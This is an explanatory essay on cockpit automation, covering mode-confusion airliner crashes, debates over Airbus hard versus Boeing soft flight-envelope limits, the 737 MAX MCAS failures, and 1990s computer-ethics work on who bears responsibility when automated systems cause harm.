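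Fernandez asked for a descent of 700 feet per minute. The knobs for vertical speed and altitude were close together, and Gopujkar probably turned the wrong one, selecting an altitude of 700 feet. The airport is nearly 3,000 feet above sea level, so this was far below the ground. The aircraft was then starting to level off at an altitude that Gopujkar had probably set earlier, and selecting a lower altitude during this transition engaged idle open descent. Sarter and Woods counted at least three ways of entering the mode. This was an indirect one, which a pilot could trigger without meaning to change modes.

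The recorders captured what followed, and the FAA's *Airbus A320-231*, a review of the accident, sets it out second by second.

| Seconds before impact | Height (feet) | Speed (knots) | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 600 | 136 | The aircraft starts to level off |
| 35 | 512 | About 132 | Fernandez asks for 700 feet per minute, and the engines go to idle |
| 28 | 400 | 129 | An automatic voice calls out the height |
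| 24 | 300 | 125 | Gopujkar remarks that they are in idle open descent |
| 14 | 200 | 118 | The engines are still at idle |
| 7 | About 125 | 106 | Fernandez says they are going down and pushes the thrust levers forward |

The crew therefore knew the name of the mode with 24 seconds left, and they could still have saved the aircraft by adding power within the next 14 seconds. They turned to the flight directors instead. Switching off both would have returned the autothrust to speed mode. Fernandez switched off his own, but Gopujkar's stayed on, so the engines stayed at idle. An automatic protection against flying too slowly commanded full power at about the time Fernandez did, but the engines needed about eight seconds to respond. The aircraft hit a golf course roughly half a mile short of the runway, struck an embankment and caught fire, killing ninety-two people.

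The recorders contradict two statements that Sarter and Woods made about the end of the flight, citing a 1990 magazine article: that the crew discovered the mode only ten seconds before impact, and that the automation had descended too fast in order to maintain speed. Gopujkar named the mode much earlier, and the aircraft lost speed while descending at a fairly ordinary rate until the last few seconds. For about 11 seconds, the crew apparently did not know that the mode had changed. After that, they knew which mode they were in but did not act on its effect on their speed.

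The display showed the speed the whole time, with an arrow showing what it would be in ten seconds. Justice Bhat, who led the court of inquiry, called the low-speed display excellent in *Report on The Accident to Indian Airlines Airbus A320 Aircraft VT-EPN* (1990), but he also found features that made the danger easier to miss. The mode label was green, even though the mode was dangerous so close to the ground, and no warning sounded when the autothrust reduced the engines to idle on an approach. The A320's thrust levers also stayed still while the autothrust changed the power, so the pilots had no lever movement to see or feel.

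The Indian government was less concerned about the fixed levers, replying that pilots should be watching the speed and that a conference of A320 operators had supported the design. It also rejected Bhat's finding that simulator training had neglected the danger of entering idle open descent by accident, arguing that crews used the mode in every normal descent from cruise. But using the mode at 20,000 feet does little to prepare a crew to find it engaged at 300 feet. Airbus prohibited its use below 1,000 feet, according to a briefing released by the FAA (2022).

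Bhat attributed the crash to the pilots' failure to realize how serious the situation was and move the thrust levers at once. He could not establish why the mode had changed, because the recorder did not store the selected altitude. The government accepted his main conclusion and added that use of the wrong knob was the most probable explanation for the mode change. It also noted that Fernandez had asked for the altitude selector to be set to 6,000 feet, in case they had to abandon the landing. If Gopujkar had done so, the aircraft could not have entered idle open descent.

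Bhat recommended replacing the vertical speed knob with a wheel that moved up and down, so that pilots could tell it from the altitude knob by touch. Airbus modified the automation to return to speed mode if the aircraft became too slow on final approach. This mode change would also happen without a pilot's command, but it would restore power instead of removing it.

### Strasbourg, 1992

On the night of January 20, 1992, five months after Billings published his first report, an Air Inter A320 with 96 people on board was approaching Strasbourg in cloud. The captain, who was flying, had 8,806 hours of experience but only 162 on the A320, according to the *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) from France's Ministry of Transport and Tourism.

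The crew had intended to follow a precise landing beam towards one end of the runway, then circle round and land from the other. This would have meant waiting for three departing aircraft, so they chose an approach directly to the runway in use and accepted radar guidance to the start of that approach. The new approach had no beam to guide the aircraft down, so the crew had to set the descent themselves.

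On the A320, pilots used the same knob to set either an angle of descent or a rate of descent, and the number appeared in the same window. A switch determined which of the two the autopilot would follow. In one mode, -3.3 meant a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, and in the other, -33 meant a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute. Sarter and Woods noted that such targets looked almost the same on the panel.

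The two instructions produce very different descents. A knot is one nautical mile per hour, and a nautical mile is about 6,076 feet. At 150 knots, an aircraft therefore covers this distance over the ground each minute:

150 × 6,076 ÷ 60 ≈ 15,190 feet

The tangent of 3.3 degrees is about 0.0577, so the descent needed to stay on the path is:

15,190 × 0.0577 ≈ 880 feet per minute

A descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute is nearly four times as fast and gives a descent angle of about 12 degrees. At that rate, the aircraft would descend from 5,000 feet, where the final approach began, to the height of the crash site in about 43 seconds. The controller cleared the crew for the final approach at 18:19. At about 18:20, the aircraft hit a wooded mountainside at about 2,620 feet, more than ten nautical miles from the runway, killing 87 people.

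The French commission never determined how the steep descent began, as the University of Bielefeld's *The Air Inter A320 Accident near Strasbourg* notes. Its hypotheses, which the FAA's *Airbus A320-111* sets out, included the crew using the wrong mode and the crew setting the wrong value. The commission considered a malfunction of the control panel very improbable but did not rule it out. Some accounts nevertheless treat the confusion between angle and rate as an established fact, including Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-111 F-GGED, Monday 20 January 1992*.

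The mode error is an attractive explanation because it requires only one mistake. The crew could have chosen the correct number for the approach and still have ended up descending at 3,300 feet per minute. But seven weeks earlier, the same captain had reported that another A320 began descending at 5,000 feet per minute as it approached its selected altitude. He overrode the autopilot and leveled off. The airline and the manufacturer never explained the event, though they suggested that the wind or his use of the airbrakes might have caused it.

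The crew apparently did not recognize the descent in time, whatever started it. The Commission of Investigation thought that the symbols on the main flight display gave pilots little chance of detecting a mix-up. It recommended showing the selected angle or rate on that display as well, and writing the number on the control panel in unambiguous units. Airbus's autopilot interface has since changed, according to Flight International, but that does not prove that the old display caused the crash. The commission said that, for the sake of safety, some of its recommendations dealt with matters it had been unable to confirm.

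The aircraft also had no ground proximity warning system. French regulators did not yet require one, and Air Inter had chosen not to install it because it gave many false alarms, as Flight International recounts. An alarm might have alerted the Strasbourg crew even if they misunderstood the autopilot panel, although nobody can say whether they would have had time to climb.

### Nagoya, 1994

On April 26, 1994, the first officer of a China Airlines A300 was flying by hand towards the runway at Nagoya when he accidentally operated the go lever, which pilots use to abandon a landing and climb away. The flight director changed to go-around mode and the engines increased power, according to the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5* (1996).

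The mode appeared on the cockpit display, and the captain told the first officer that he had triggered the lever and should disengage the mode. It stayed on, and the crew then engaged the autopilot, which began commanding a climb. The first officer still wanted to land, so he pushed the control wheel forward.

The first officer's wheel moved the elevators, the hinged surfaces at the back of the tailplane. The autopilot could tilt the whole tailplane. As the first officer pushed the nose down, the autopilot moved the tailplane to bring it up again, so for a while the two efforts largely canceled out. The aircraft continued towards the runway, but it was increasingly out of balance, and no alarm alerted the crew to the tailplane's position. (In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, software also moved the tailplane against the pilots' efforts.)

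The captain eventually took control, found that he could not keep the nose down, and decided to climb away after all. With high power and the tailplane set fully nose-up, the aircraft climbed steeply, lost speed and stalled. It crashed near the runway, killing 264 of the 271 people on board. *A306, vicinity Nagoya Japan, 1994*, a summary of the investigation, says that the captain's delay in taking over made the situation worse.

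At Nagoya, at least one pilot knew which mode was engaged, but the crew failed to get out of it and did not understand what the autopilot would do if they opposed it with the controls. Eight months earlier, Sarter and Woods had reported that seven of their 20 pilots did not know any way to leave an automatic approach mode. The aircraft and the mode were different, but the gap in knowledge was similar.

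The first officer's reaction was also natural, since pushing the wheel forward normally lowers the nose and a pilot flying by hand would expect it to work. In this mode, however, pushing the wheel did not disconnect the autopilot. FlightGlobal reported that the Japanese commission criticized the design of the flight-control system as well as the pilots' errors and the airline's training.

After similar incidents, Airbus had already developed a modification that would disconnect the autopilot when a pilot pushed hard on the wheel in go-around mode, but it only recommended the change. China Airlines did not consider it urgent and planned to install it when the flight-control computers next needed repair. Regulators made the modification mandatory after the crash.

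### Ways to make the modes easier to follow

The simplest remedy Sarter and Woods proposed was fewer modes. But designers add modes because airlines want different things from the same aircraft, and because a mode that saves fuel in cruise may be a poor choice near an airport. Removing a mode can make the system easier to understand but leave pilots without a useful option.

Better displays would help pilots follow the modes that remain. Since busy pilots already have many things to look at, Sarter and Woods suggested announcing mode changes through sound or touch. They also proposed a display showing what the automation had recently done and was likely to do next. To be accurate, its predictions would have to allow for later events, such as a controller's instruction to stop a climb. They thought researchers had barely begun to establish which designs would work.

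They wanted pilots to keep practicing unusual situations in training throughout their careers, because such situations are rare and a pilot may not need the knowledge until years after the course. Learning the steps for engaging a mode does not prepare a pilot for what to do when it engages by accident.

Another possibility was to require every crew member and the computer to accept each input before it took effect. This extension of management by consent might have led Fernandez to notice that Gopujkar had selected an altitude instead of a rate of descent. Sarter and Woods saw that it could also defeat one purpose of automation and teamwork, which is to spare each pilot from checking everything.

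Designers could also make the computer block a mistaken input. This works best when only one action makes sense. No aircraft could have flown at 700 feet above sea level over Bangalore, so a computer with data on the height of the ground could have rejected that altitude. A descent of 3,300 feet per minute is harder to reject, because it may be reasonable at high altitude. To judge whether it was a mistake, the computer would need information about where the aircraft was and what the pilot was trying to do.

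## Should a pilot always be able to overrule the computer?

Airbus and Boeing answered this question differently when they designed fly-by-wire airliners. An Airbus in normal operation has hard limits, which the pilot cannot exceed no matter how far they pull the control. The Boeing 777 has soft limits. The controls get heavier and warnings start as the pilot approaches one, but they can exceed it if they keep pulling.

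Airbus (2023) lists its limits, which include limits on speed, bank, pitch, structural load and angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air). If that angle is too steep, the wing stalls, losing much of its lift. The limits remain in place after any single failure, but some combinations of failures remove some or all of them.

Pilots measure the load in g, where 1 g is the weight of the aircraft, the load the wings carry in level flight. Engineers design airliners for 2.5 g, and regulations require a 50 percent margin before the structure fails, at about 3.75 g. Airbus software stops the pilot at 2.5 g, so the argument is largely about who should control that margin.

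### The same pull in two aircraft

Suppose a ground proximity warning sounds in an airliner descending towards a ridge. In *Pilot Authority and Aircraft Protections*, a report for the pilots' union, Rogers (1999) described what each aircraft manufacturer wanted the crew to do.

In an Airbus, the pilot pulls the sidestick all the way back and selects full thrust. Any extended speed brakes (wing panels that slow the aircraft) retract automatically. The computers raise the nose until the aircraft reaches either the maximum permitted g or the best angle of attack, depending on its speed, so the pilot doesn't have to judge how hard to pull.

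In a 777, the pilot applies full thrust, levels the wings, raises the nose to 20 degrees and retracts the speed brakes by hand. A symbol on the display shows how much higher the nose can safely go, and the control column shakes when the aircraft is close to a stall. The pilot can pull through the increasing resistance and stall the aircraft or, at high speed, exceed 2.5 g. Only the heavier controls indicate that the aircraft has reached 2.5 g.

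A simplified calculation shows what the extra g is worth. An aircraft that pulls out of a dive at constant speed loses this much height before it is level:

height lost = (V² ÷ g) × ln[(n − cos γ) ÷ (n − 1)]

Here V is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity, n is the load in g and γ is the angle of the dive. At 300 knots in a 20-degree dive, the aircraft loses about 310 feet at 2.5 g and about 170 feet at 3.75 g. The 140-foot difference could matter because, according to *Safety in Avionics* (Evans, 1999), about 100 feet determines survival in most such accidents.

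The extra g is available only at high speed. Lift increases with the square of speed, so an aircraft must fly at about 1.6 times its normal stalling speed before its wings can produce 2.5 g. On a slow approach, it would stall before it reached the load limit. There the Airbus pilot gives up very little and gains a computer that can hold the aircraft just short of the stall.

Rogers's committee tried the maneuver in an Airbus A330-200 and a Boeing 777-300 at the manufacturers' test centers. The soft limits gave no distinct advantage, and pilots reached their targets faster and more consistently in the Airbus. The evaluators still preferred soft limits because a pilot might need the aircraft's full performance in a situation the designers had not foreseen, but they called this preference subjective. The Airbus result is more persuasive because it came from a union that was campaigning for pilots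 to have an override.

The committee also found that no US airline flying these Airbus models used Airbus's recommended procedure, because none thought it prudent to pull the stick fully back. Pilots trained on older aircraft had good reason to pull gently, but in an Airbus this habit wasted the main benefit of the hard limits.

### Reasons for and against an override

Boeing (2000) stated its philosophy in a sales announcement: "pilots, not computers, should have final authority over an airplane". It also said that its linked controls and moving throttles let each pilot see and feel what the other pilot or the autopilot was commanding.

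John Lauber, who ran Airbus's safety office in Washington, explained to Evans the case for hard limits. Most fatal accidents involved flying into terrain or losing control, so Airbus had asked what fly-by-wire could do to prevent them. Few airline pilots experienced anything near 2.5 g in training, and Lauber saw no reason to let them enter that regime for the first time in an emergency.

Airbus may also have had a mechanical reason. Rogers cited unpublished research by Boeing and the research company Calspan suggesting that gradually increasing resistance works poorly on a control that moves only a short distance, like the Airbus sidestick. He inferred that Airbus might have had no choice. This evidence is weak, since Boeing was Airbus's competitor.

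Both sides could cite the China Airlines 747 mishap of 1985. When the autopilot reached its limits and disconnected, the aircraft rolled over and fell about six miles in two minutes. The crew pulled about 5 g to recover, and the stress tore off large parts of the tail. Rogers thought the case showed that pilots sometimes need more than 2.5 g. Lauber replied that an Airbus A340 would have descended to maintain its speed and never entered the dive. Both could be right, because a system that prevents most upsets could still make one of the rest unsurvivable.

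Rogers proposed a button on the sidestick that would raise the limit to 3 g, and to 3.5 g on a second press. Lauber objected that the extra half g could turn an approaching stall into a real one, and that there were no data on which to base procedures or training for the button. His second objection would apply to almost any emergency control that pilots rarely need. Rogers's committee still thought the best design would combine the easy, repeatable Airbus pull with a way to override the limit.

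Rogers also argued that if the law makes the pilot in command the final authority over the aircraft, software should not block the pilot's orders. But every aircraft limits its pilot somehow. Rogers acknowledged that even in an older airliner, mechanical stops prevent the pilot from deflecting the elevator by 90 degrees. The legal rule does not specify which limits are compatible with final authority. Software limits are more contentious because they can prevent the pilot from using performance that the aircraft is physically able to deliver.

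Billings preferred soft limits. He wrote that a hard limit puts the designers in ultimate command instead of the pilots. He advised that designers should have "truly compelling reasons" before they prevent pilots from exceeding normal limits. He also worried that pilots who felt protected might become less careful about approaching the limits.

He had some cases to support this. One crew had needed an abrupt 50-degree bank to avoid a collision. Several others had exceeded the legal load limit and nearly always brought the aircraft back, though damaged. The first case is weak evidence against Airbus's approach, because the A320 allows up to 67 degrees of bank. The others are more relevant, but nobody can know how many of those crews would have got into trouble in an aircraft with hard limits. Billings admitted that such emergencies were too rare to provide much evidence for either philosophy.

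### What the accidents can settle

Hard limits might have saved a Boeing 757 that hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. According to a calculation in the accident report, which Rogers quoted, the aircraft could have been climbing 300 feet above the point of impact if the pilots had held the best angle of attack perfectly. Holding that angle by hand is very hard for a frightened pilot, but Airbus computers do it when the pilot pulls the stick fully back.

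Other accidents show that designers can be wrong about what a pilot will need. In 1993, a Lufthansa A320 landed on a wet runway in Warsaw. The software allowed reverse thrust only when there was weight on both main landing gear legs, to prevent pilots from using it in the air. The aircraft skimmed over the water without pressing firmly enough on its wheels, so the computers treated it as airborne. By the time reverse thrust and the other braking devices became available, there was too little runway left. The investigators recommended that Airbus look into letting pilots use these devices in an emergency regardless of the software's conditions. Airbus instead changed the conditions, and by 1999 pilots still had no manual override.

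The software can also apply the correct limits to incorrect data about the aircraft. In 2008, a faulty unit on a Qantas A330 off Western Australia supplied false angle-of-attack readings. The flight computers twice pushed the nose down, injuring more than 100 people. The captain pulled back on the sidestick, but at first it had no effect.

These cases show that denying pilots an override can do harm, and that pilots can fail to get the best out of an aircraft without limits, but not which happens more often. Airbus reports 89 percent fewer loss-of-control accidents in the latest generation of airliners with envelope protection. But it counts the Boeing 777 and 787 among modern aircraft with such protection, so the figure does not appear to separate hard limits from soft ones. The newer aircraft also have better displays and other safety equipment. The statistic supports envelope protection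 in general, but is little evidence on whether pilots should be able to override it.

### When the machine notices first

Warning systems are a better argument for machine authority because they can detect dangers that the crew has missed. Billings accepted that people can't sense everything they need to fly, and that some decisions have to be made faster than people can make them. Besides ground proximity warnings, Congress had required airlines to install equipment that warned of other aircraft and of wind shear, a sudden change in the wind that can make an aircraft lose speed and height.

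In 2002, a Russian Tupolev and a cargo Boeing were converging at night over Überlingen, Germany. Their collision warning systems correctly directed the Tupolev crew to climb and the Boeing crew to descend, but an air traffic controller had told the Tupolev crew to descend. They followed the controller, and the aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board. Pilots are now instructed to follow the warning system if it conflicts with a controller.

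The equipment at Überlingen only gave advice, as did all the warning systems Billings discussed. A computer that flew the maneuver itself would avoid pilot hesitation, but it would also act on false alarms. Early ground proximity systems produced so many false alarms that crews stopped trusting them. In at least two accidents, pilots ignored, disabled or responded slowly to a genuine warning, and an automatic climb might have saved the aircraft.

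It could also have endangered others. Airbus was considering automatic terrain recovery for the very large aircraft that became the A380, and Rogers called it unconscionable to let such a system take over without a pilot override. He pointed out that aircraft waiting to land often circle above one another. An instrument that measures height above the ground can register the aircraft below as terrain and trigger a false warning, and an automatic climb could then cause a collision.

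Warning systems miss hazards too. *Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019) describes a DC-9 that met severe wind shear at 275 feet and crashed at Charlotte, North Carolina, in 1994. The designers had suppressed the wind shear warning while the flaps were moving, and the crew was moving them at the time.

Billings's guidelines leave automation little room to act on its own. He wanted it to be predictable and expected it to fail sometimes, so designers have to define in advance the situations in which it may act alone and give the pilot a ready override. He added that control automation should never be able to cause a stall, an overspeed or contact with the ground without explicit instructions from the pilot, "and possibly not then". Airbus later built something close to this limited autonomy for collision avoidance. On suitably equipped aircraft, the autopilot can fly the avoidance maneuver,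 and the pilot can disconnect it and take over.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

A system on the 737 MAX contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people, even though it seemed to satisfy the same conditions. It acted in one defined situation, and pilots could stop it with two switches in the cockpit.

Boeing gave the MAX larger engines than earlier 737s and mounted them higher and farther forward. At high angles of attack, the engine housings generated extra lift ahead of the aircraft's center of gravity. Certification rules require the controls to become steadily heavier as an aircraft approaches a stall, but the extra lift made it too easy for a pilot to keep raising the nose. To correct this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and the angle of attack was too high, MCAS tilted the tailplane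 to push the nose down.

The original version was for steep turns at high speed. It required both a high angle of attack and a high g load, and could move the tailplane by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016, after flight tests revealed handling problems at low speed as well, Boeing extended the system. An aircraft can approach a low-speed stall at about 1 g, so Boeing removed the g condition. The tailplane is also less effective at low speed, so MCAS now had to move it farther. Each activation could last up to 9.26 seconds:

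0.27 degrees per second × 9.26 seconds ≈ 2.5 degrees

Without the g condition, MCAS relied mainly on a small vane on the side of the nose, which measures the angle of attack, to detect danger. The 737 has two vanes, but MCAS used only one per flight. Vanes were known to fail. In 1999, Rogers cited a conversation with Boeing's director of flight test about lightning that had welded both vanes on an aircraft, causing false stall warnings. He wrote that a warning system pilots cannot override is in command of the aircraft.

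MCAS could also activate repeatedly. Pilots adjust the tailplane, or trim, with thumb switches on the control column. MCAS stopped if a pilot trimmed the nose up, but it could start again five seconds after the pilot released the switches if the vane still indicated a high angle of attack. Boeing had limited the size of each movement but not the number of movements, so a few activations without enough correction in between could leave the pilot unable to hold the nose up.

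Airlines wanted to move their 737 pilots to the MAX without expensive simulator training. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required that training, as a US House committee reported in 2020. In March 2016, Boeing asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed believed that MCAS operated only in rare high-speed maneuvers.

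Boeing assumed that pilots would treat an unwanted activation like a runaway tailplane, a fault for which they already had a procedure, and would respond within about four seconds. The House committee found that one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and judged the outcome catastrophic. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to the moving tailplane without simulating the other alarms that a faulty vane would set off.

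At Nagoya, a crew and the aircraft's software had already worked against each other in controlling the tailplane. The FAA's *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996) had warned that such breakdowns were not limited to one manufacturer.

### Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines

On October 28, 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Bali with a replacement angle-of-attack vane that read 21 degrees too high. The column shook to warn of a stall, the two pilots' instruments disagreed, and the nose kept going down after the flaps retracted. The crew had never heard of MCAS, but they turned off the electric trim with the two cutout switches, adjusted the tailplane by hand and flew on to Jakarta. An extra pilot was also in the cockpit. Afterwards, the crew did not tell the maintenance staff everything that happened.

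A different crew flew the same aircraft out of Jakarta the next morning. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times with the thumb switches while the first officer searched the handbook for a procedure. The captain then handed over the controls, apparently without explaining how much he had been trimming. The first officer made only brief corrections, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea about 12 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board.

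The second crew had the same switches and legal authority as the first. But they had no explanation for why the nose kept dropping, and it was hard to work one out while a shaking column and several other alarms distracted them. The Bali flight shows that a crew could recover without that explanation, but that does not make it reasonable for a design to depend on every crew finding the right switches under such conditions.

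Boeing and the FAA then reminded airlines of the procedure, and Boeing told them that MCAS existed. On March 10, 2019, a vane failed on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX just after takeoff from Addis Ababa. This crew did use the cutout switches, but they had left the engines at takeoff power, and the plane was flying so fast that the force of the air on the tail made the manual trim wheel too hard to turn. Earlier 737s had a switch that cut off automatic trim but left the pilots' thumb switches working, whereas either switch on the MAX disabled both. The crew eventually turned the electric trim back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people on board. Investigators disagreed about how much the crew's handling of the speed had contributed.

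The Lion Air crew had the authority to overrule the computer but lacked the information they needed to use it. The Addis Ababa crew had more information and found the override, but using it disabled the electric trim they needed to recover. Billings's requirements explain most of what went wrong in the design.

| Requirement | MCAS before the crashes |
|---|---|
| The pilot is in command | Switches could stop it, but only if the crew diagnosed the problem quickly, and they disabled the pilots' electric trim too |
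| The pilot is involved | Largely met, since MCAS acted only when a pilot was flying by hand |
| The pilot is informed | The manual did not describe it, and no message announced that it was operating |
| The pilot can monitor the automation | The trim wheels visibly turned, but they also turn in normal flight, and an alert for disagreeing vanes did not work on either aircraft |
| The automation is predictable | It resumed after the pilot corrected it, and pulling back on the column did not stop it as it stopped other automatic trim |
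| The automation monitors the pilot | It was meant to catch a pilot raising the nose too far, but relied on one vane |
| Pilot and automation know each other's intent | Crews did not know what it was trying to do, and it did not treat their repeated corrections as a sign of a fault |

The requirement to be involved differs from the others. Both crews were flying by hand and struggling to control their aircraft, so neither had drifted into the passive monitoring that worried Billings. Being busy did not help them understand the system, and probably made it harder.

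Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide in March 2019, and the FAA cleared it to return in November 2020, shortly before Congress tightened the certification law. MCAS now compares both vanes and shuts off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, instead of repeatedly while a false reading persists. The manual now describes MCAS, pilots practice with it in a simulator, and the alert for disagreeing vanes works on every aircraft. Boeing also limited how far MCAS can move the tailplane, so pilots can always hold the nose up by pulling back on the column, even before they know what is wrong.

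## What did computer ethicists of the 1990s ask of system designers?

Intensive care units of the early 1990s had closed-loop drug systems, which worked something like an autopilot. They measured a patient's condition, calculated how much of a drug to give, and gave it without waiting for a doctor or nurse. Supporters claimed that these systems were safer and more effective than people giving drugs by hand, and that they saved nurses work. But a computer might give the wrong drug because it checked fewer things than a doctor at the bedside would, or because its programmers had not allowed for an unusual patient. This raised the question of whether the computer itself could be partly to blame.

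Batya Friedman, a computer scientist at Mills College, and Peter Kahn of the University of Houston argued in "Human Agency and Responsible Computing" (1992) that computers cannot be morally responsible for what they do. They wanted software designers to build systems that left users in no doubt about this. The full paper appears in Weckert's anthology *Computer Ethics* (2007).

### Why a computer cannot take the blame

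Friedman and Kahn began by comparing two imaginary deaths. In one, the ground shifts and a boulder rolls down a mountain and kills a hiker. In the other, someone who wants the hiker dead pushes the same boulder, knowing what it will do. Both deaths have a cause, but only the person who pushed the boulder is morally responsible, because only that person acted intentionally. They concluded that a thing cannot be morally responsible unless it can have beliefs, desires and intentions.

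Friedman and Kahn next had to show that human intentions affect what people do. They could not disprove the skeptical view that intentions are a by-product of brain processes that would have produced the same behavior anyway, but they saw no positive evidence for it and thought nobody could live as if it were true. For instance, people would have to stop distinguishing between accidental and deliberate harm.

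Finally, they used the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese room" to argue that computers have no intentions. Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined sitting in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols and a rule book in English for matching them. People outside hand in questions, and he follows the rules to hand back answers that could have come from a native speaker, though he understands neither the questions nor the answers. A computer also manipulates symbols according to rules, so Searle concluded that running a program could not make it understand either. If he was right, only people can be morally responsible for what happens when they use computers.

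Philosophers have disputed this last step ever since Searle published the argument in 1980. Friedman and Kahn limited their claim to computers as people could conceive of them in 1992. Today's far more capable computers have not settled the dispute, because Searle already assumed the computer's answers were perfect. On the other side, the philosopher William Bechtel held that a computer could have intentions and be responsible for its decisions. But he thought people would still be responsible for preparing the computer for that role, according to an older entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Someone who rejects the Chinese room argument can therefore still accept much of what Friedman and Kahn asked of designers.

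### Delegating a decision

Friedman and Kahn thought a design could distort users' sense of responsibility in two ways. It could reduce users to mechanical tasks whose purpose they barely understood, so that they no longer felt accountable for the results. It could also make the computer seem to have intentions of its own, so that users blamed the computer. They advised against interfaces that imitate people, citing an experiment in which nuclear plant operators expected an expert system to know about a cooling failure without being told.

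When people delegate decisions to a computer, both distortions can occur. Friedman and Kahn's main example was APACHE, a computer model for deciding when to withdraw life support from intensive care patients. The model existed, but doctors were not yet using it on patients. Friedman and Kahn imagined a closed-loop version that would make the decision and then turn off the equipment. The machine would appear to the patient's family to have decided that the patient should die, and the doctors could distance themselves from that decision.

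Some of APACHE's developers opposed using it this way. They wanted it to recommend a course of action and leave the decision to the doctor, and they wrote that its predictions "should never dictate clinical decisions" because doctors have to consider more than physiological data. Friedman and Kahn preferred this arrangement but doubted that it would last. If the recommendations proved good year after year, doctors would come to trust them, and following them would become normal practice. A doctor who disagreed would then have to challenge the medical community as well as the program. In effect, the computer would be making the decisions, even though the software had not changed.

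Billings had a similar worry about pilots who agree to the same prompt on every flight. Friedman and Kahn were predicting that doctors would come to trust the program more, and had no evidence of this from hospitals. Following the program may still be the responsible choice if it predicts survival better than the doctor does. The danger is that the doctor will stop checking whether a particular patient is an exception.

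Friedman and Kahn's remedy was participatory design, in which a system's future users help to design it. In one project, hospital nurses helped decide which problems a new record-keeping system should solve and how it should work. Friedman and Kahn thought this gave users grounds to see themselves as responsible for the system's design and use. It probably helps the nurses who take part, but it does less for nurses who arrive five years later. The slow growth of trust that worried Friedman and Kahn would also happen mostly after the design work was over.

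Friedman and Kahn called their proposals initial sketches, because little research had addressed the question directly. They wanted researchers to find out how users thought about responsibility.

### Interviews with 29 students

In *It's the Computer's Fault*, Friedman and Millett (1995) reported 90-minute interviews with 29 computer science undergraduates at a research university in California. The students considered a computer error that gave a cancer patient too much radiation and another that led a hiring system to reject a qualified applicant.

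Each scenario came in three versions. In one, the computer worked without human involvement. In another, someone with little authority or expertise, such as a hospital orderly, operated it. In the third, an expert with authority, such as the patient's doctor, oversaw it.

Seventy-nine percent of the students said that computers could make decisions, 45 percent said that computers could have intentions, and 83 percent said at least one of the two. On average, 21 percent, or about six students, consistently blamed the computer for the error.

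The 83 percent is less striking than it sounds. Nearly all the students described computers as following fixed rules or lacking free will, and they disagreed about whether this counted as making decisions. All who thought computers could make decisions also said these decisions differed from human ones.

The blame is also hard to interpret. When students blamed the computer, 96 percent of their reasons referred to its part in the events that led to the harm. When they blamed people, 80 percent of their reasons referred to a failure to meet a reasonable standard, such as negligence. Some students who blamed the computer may therefore have meant only that it caused the harm, as someone might blame an icy path for a fall.

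Friedman and Millett found no significant difference in blame between the three levels of human involvement. But so few students blamed the computer that the study could easily have missed a difference. When students excused people, 41 percent of their reasons involved deference to an authority, such as someone with more power or knowledge. A doctor who followed APACHE because everybody else did could make this kind of excuse.

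All the students were men. The researchers had tried to interview equal numbers of men and women, but too few women were studying computer science at the university. Even if the 29 students had been a random sample, a result of six would be compatible with about 10 to 38 percent of the wider population, and they all studied computer science at one university. The students were also judging other people in stories, so their answers do not show whether someone who operates such a machine feels less responsible, as Friedman and Kahn had feared.

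Friedman and Millett concluded that the system should make clear to users that a person, not the computer, is responsible for the consequences. This advice is incomplete because a designer could follow it by putting the orderly's name on the screen, which would not help the orderly recognize a dangerous dose.

### Why nobody steps forward

The radiation scenario resembled the real case of the Therac-25, a treatment machine that gave massive overdoses to six patients between 1985 and 1987, three of whom died. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher at Princeton, discussed the case in "Computing and Accountability" (1994), also in Weckert's anthology. She argued that four barriers were making it harder to hold anyone accountable for harm that involved computers.

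One barrier is the problem of many hands. People usually blame someone who helped cause a harm and was at fault, whether through intent, recklessness or carelessness. With the Therac-25, the technicians who entered the doses were closest to the injuries, but other people had made the decisions that left the machine dangerous. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, replaced the mechanical safeguards against overdoses in earlier models with software. It also reused code from those models, where the safeguards had hidden the code's faults. It tested the machine inadequately and responded slowly to reports of injuries. At one hospital, the equipment for watching patients during treatment was not working.

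Nissenbaum thought it was a mistake to conclude that nobody was to blame. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who had investigated the case in detail, wrote that they did not wish to criticize the manufacturer or anyone else. Nissenbaum replied that their evidence of poor engineering was an excellent place to start assigning accountability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the 737 MAX crashes as a more recent example of the problem of many hands.

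Another barrier is the belief that bugs are inevitable. Any large program will contain some, so it can seem unfair to hold anyone accountable for them. Nissenbaum contrasted the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, which collapsed even though its builders had followed the best knowledge of their day, with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which NASA launched despite known problems with its seals. Bugs can be of either kind, and treating them all as inevitable excuses even those that people knew about.

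People also use the computer as a scapegoat, as when a bank clerk blames it for a mistake. Nobody would excuse a murderer because the bullet was the more direct cause of death, but blaming a computer seems more reasonable because it does work that a person used to be accountable for. Nissenbaum did not want accountability for that work to depend on whether computers really think or intend anything. Her argument is therefore less vulnerable than Friedman and Kahn's, since it holds whether or not the Chinese room argument is sound.

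The fourth barrier is ownership without liability. Software companies demanded strong property rights in their programs while denying responsibility for the harm those programs caused. In one license, Apple provided its software "as is" and refused to pay for damage from defects, even if someone had warned it that such damage was possible. Nissenbaum contrasted this with dog owners, who are responsible when their dogs bite someone.

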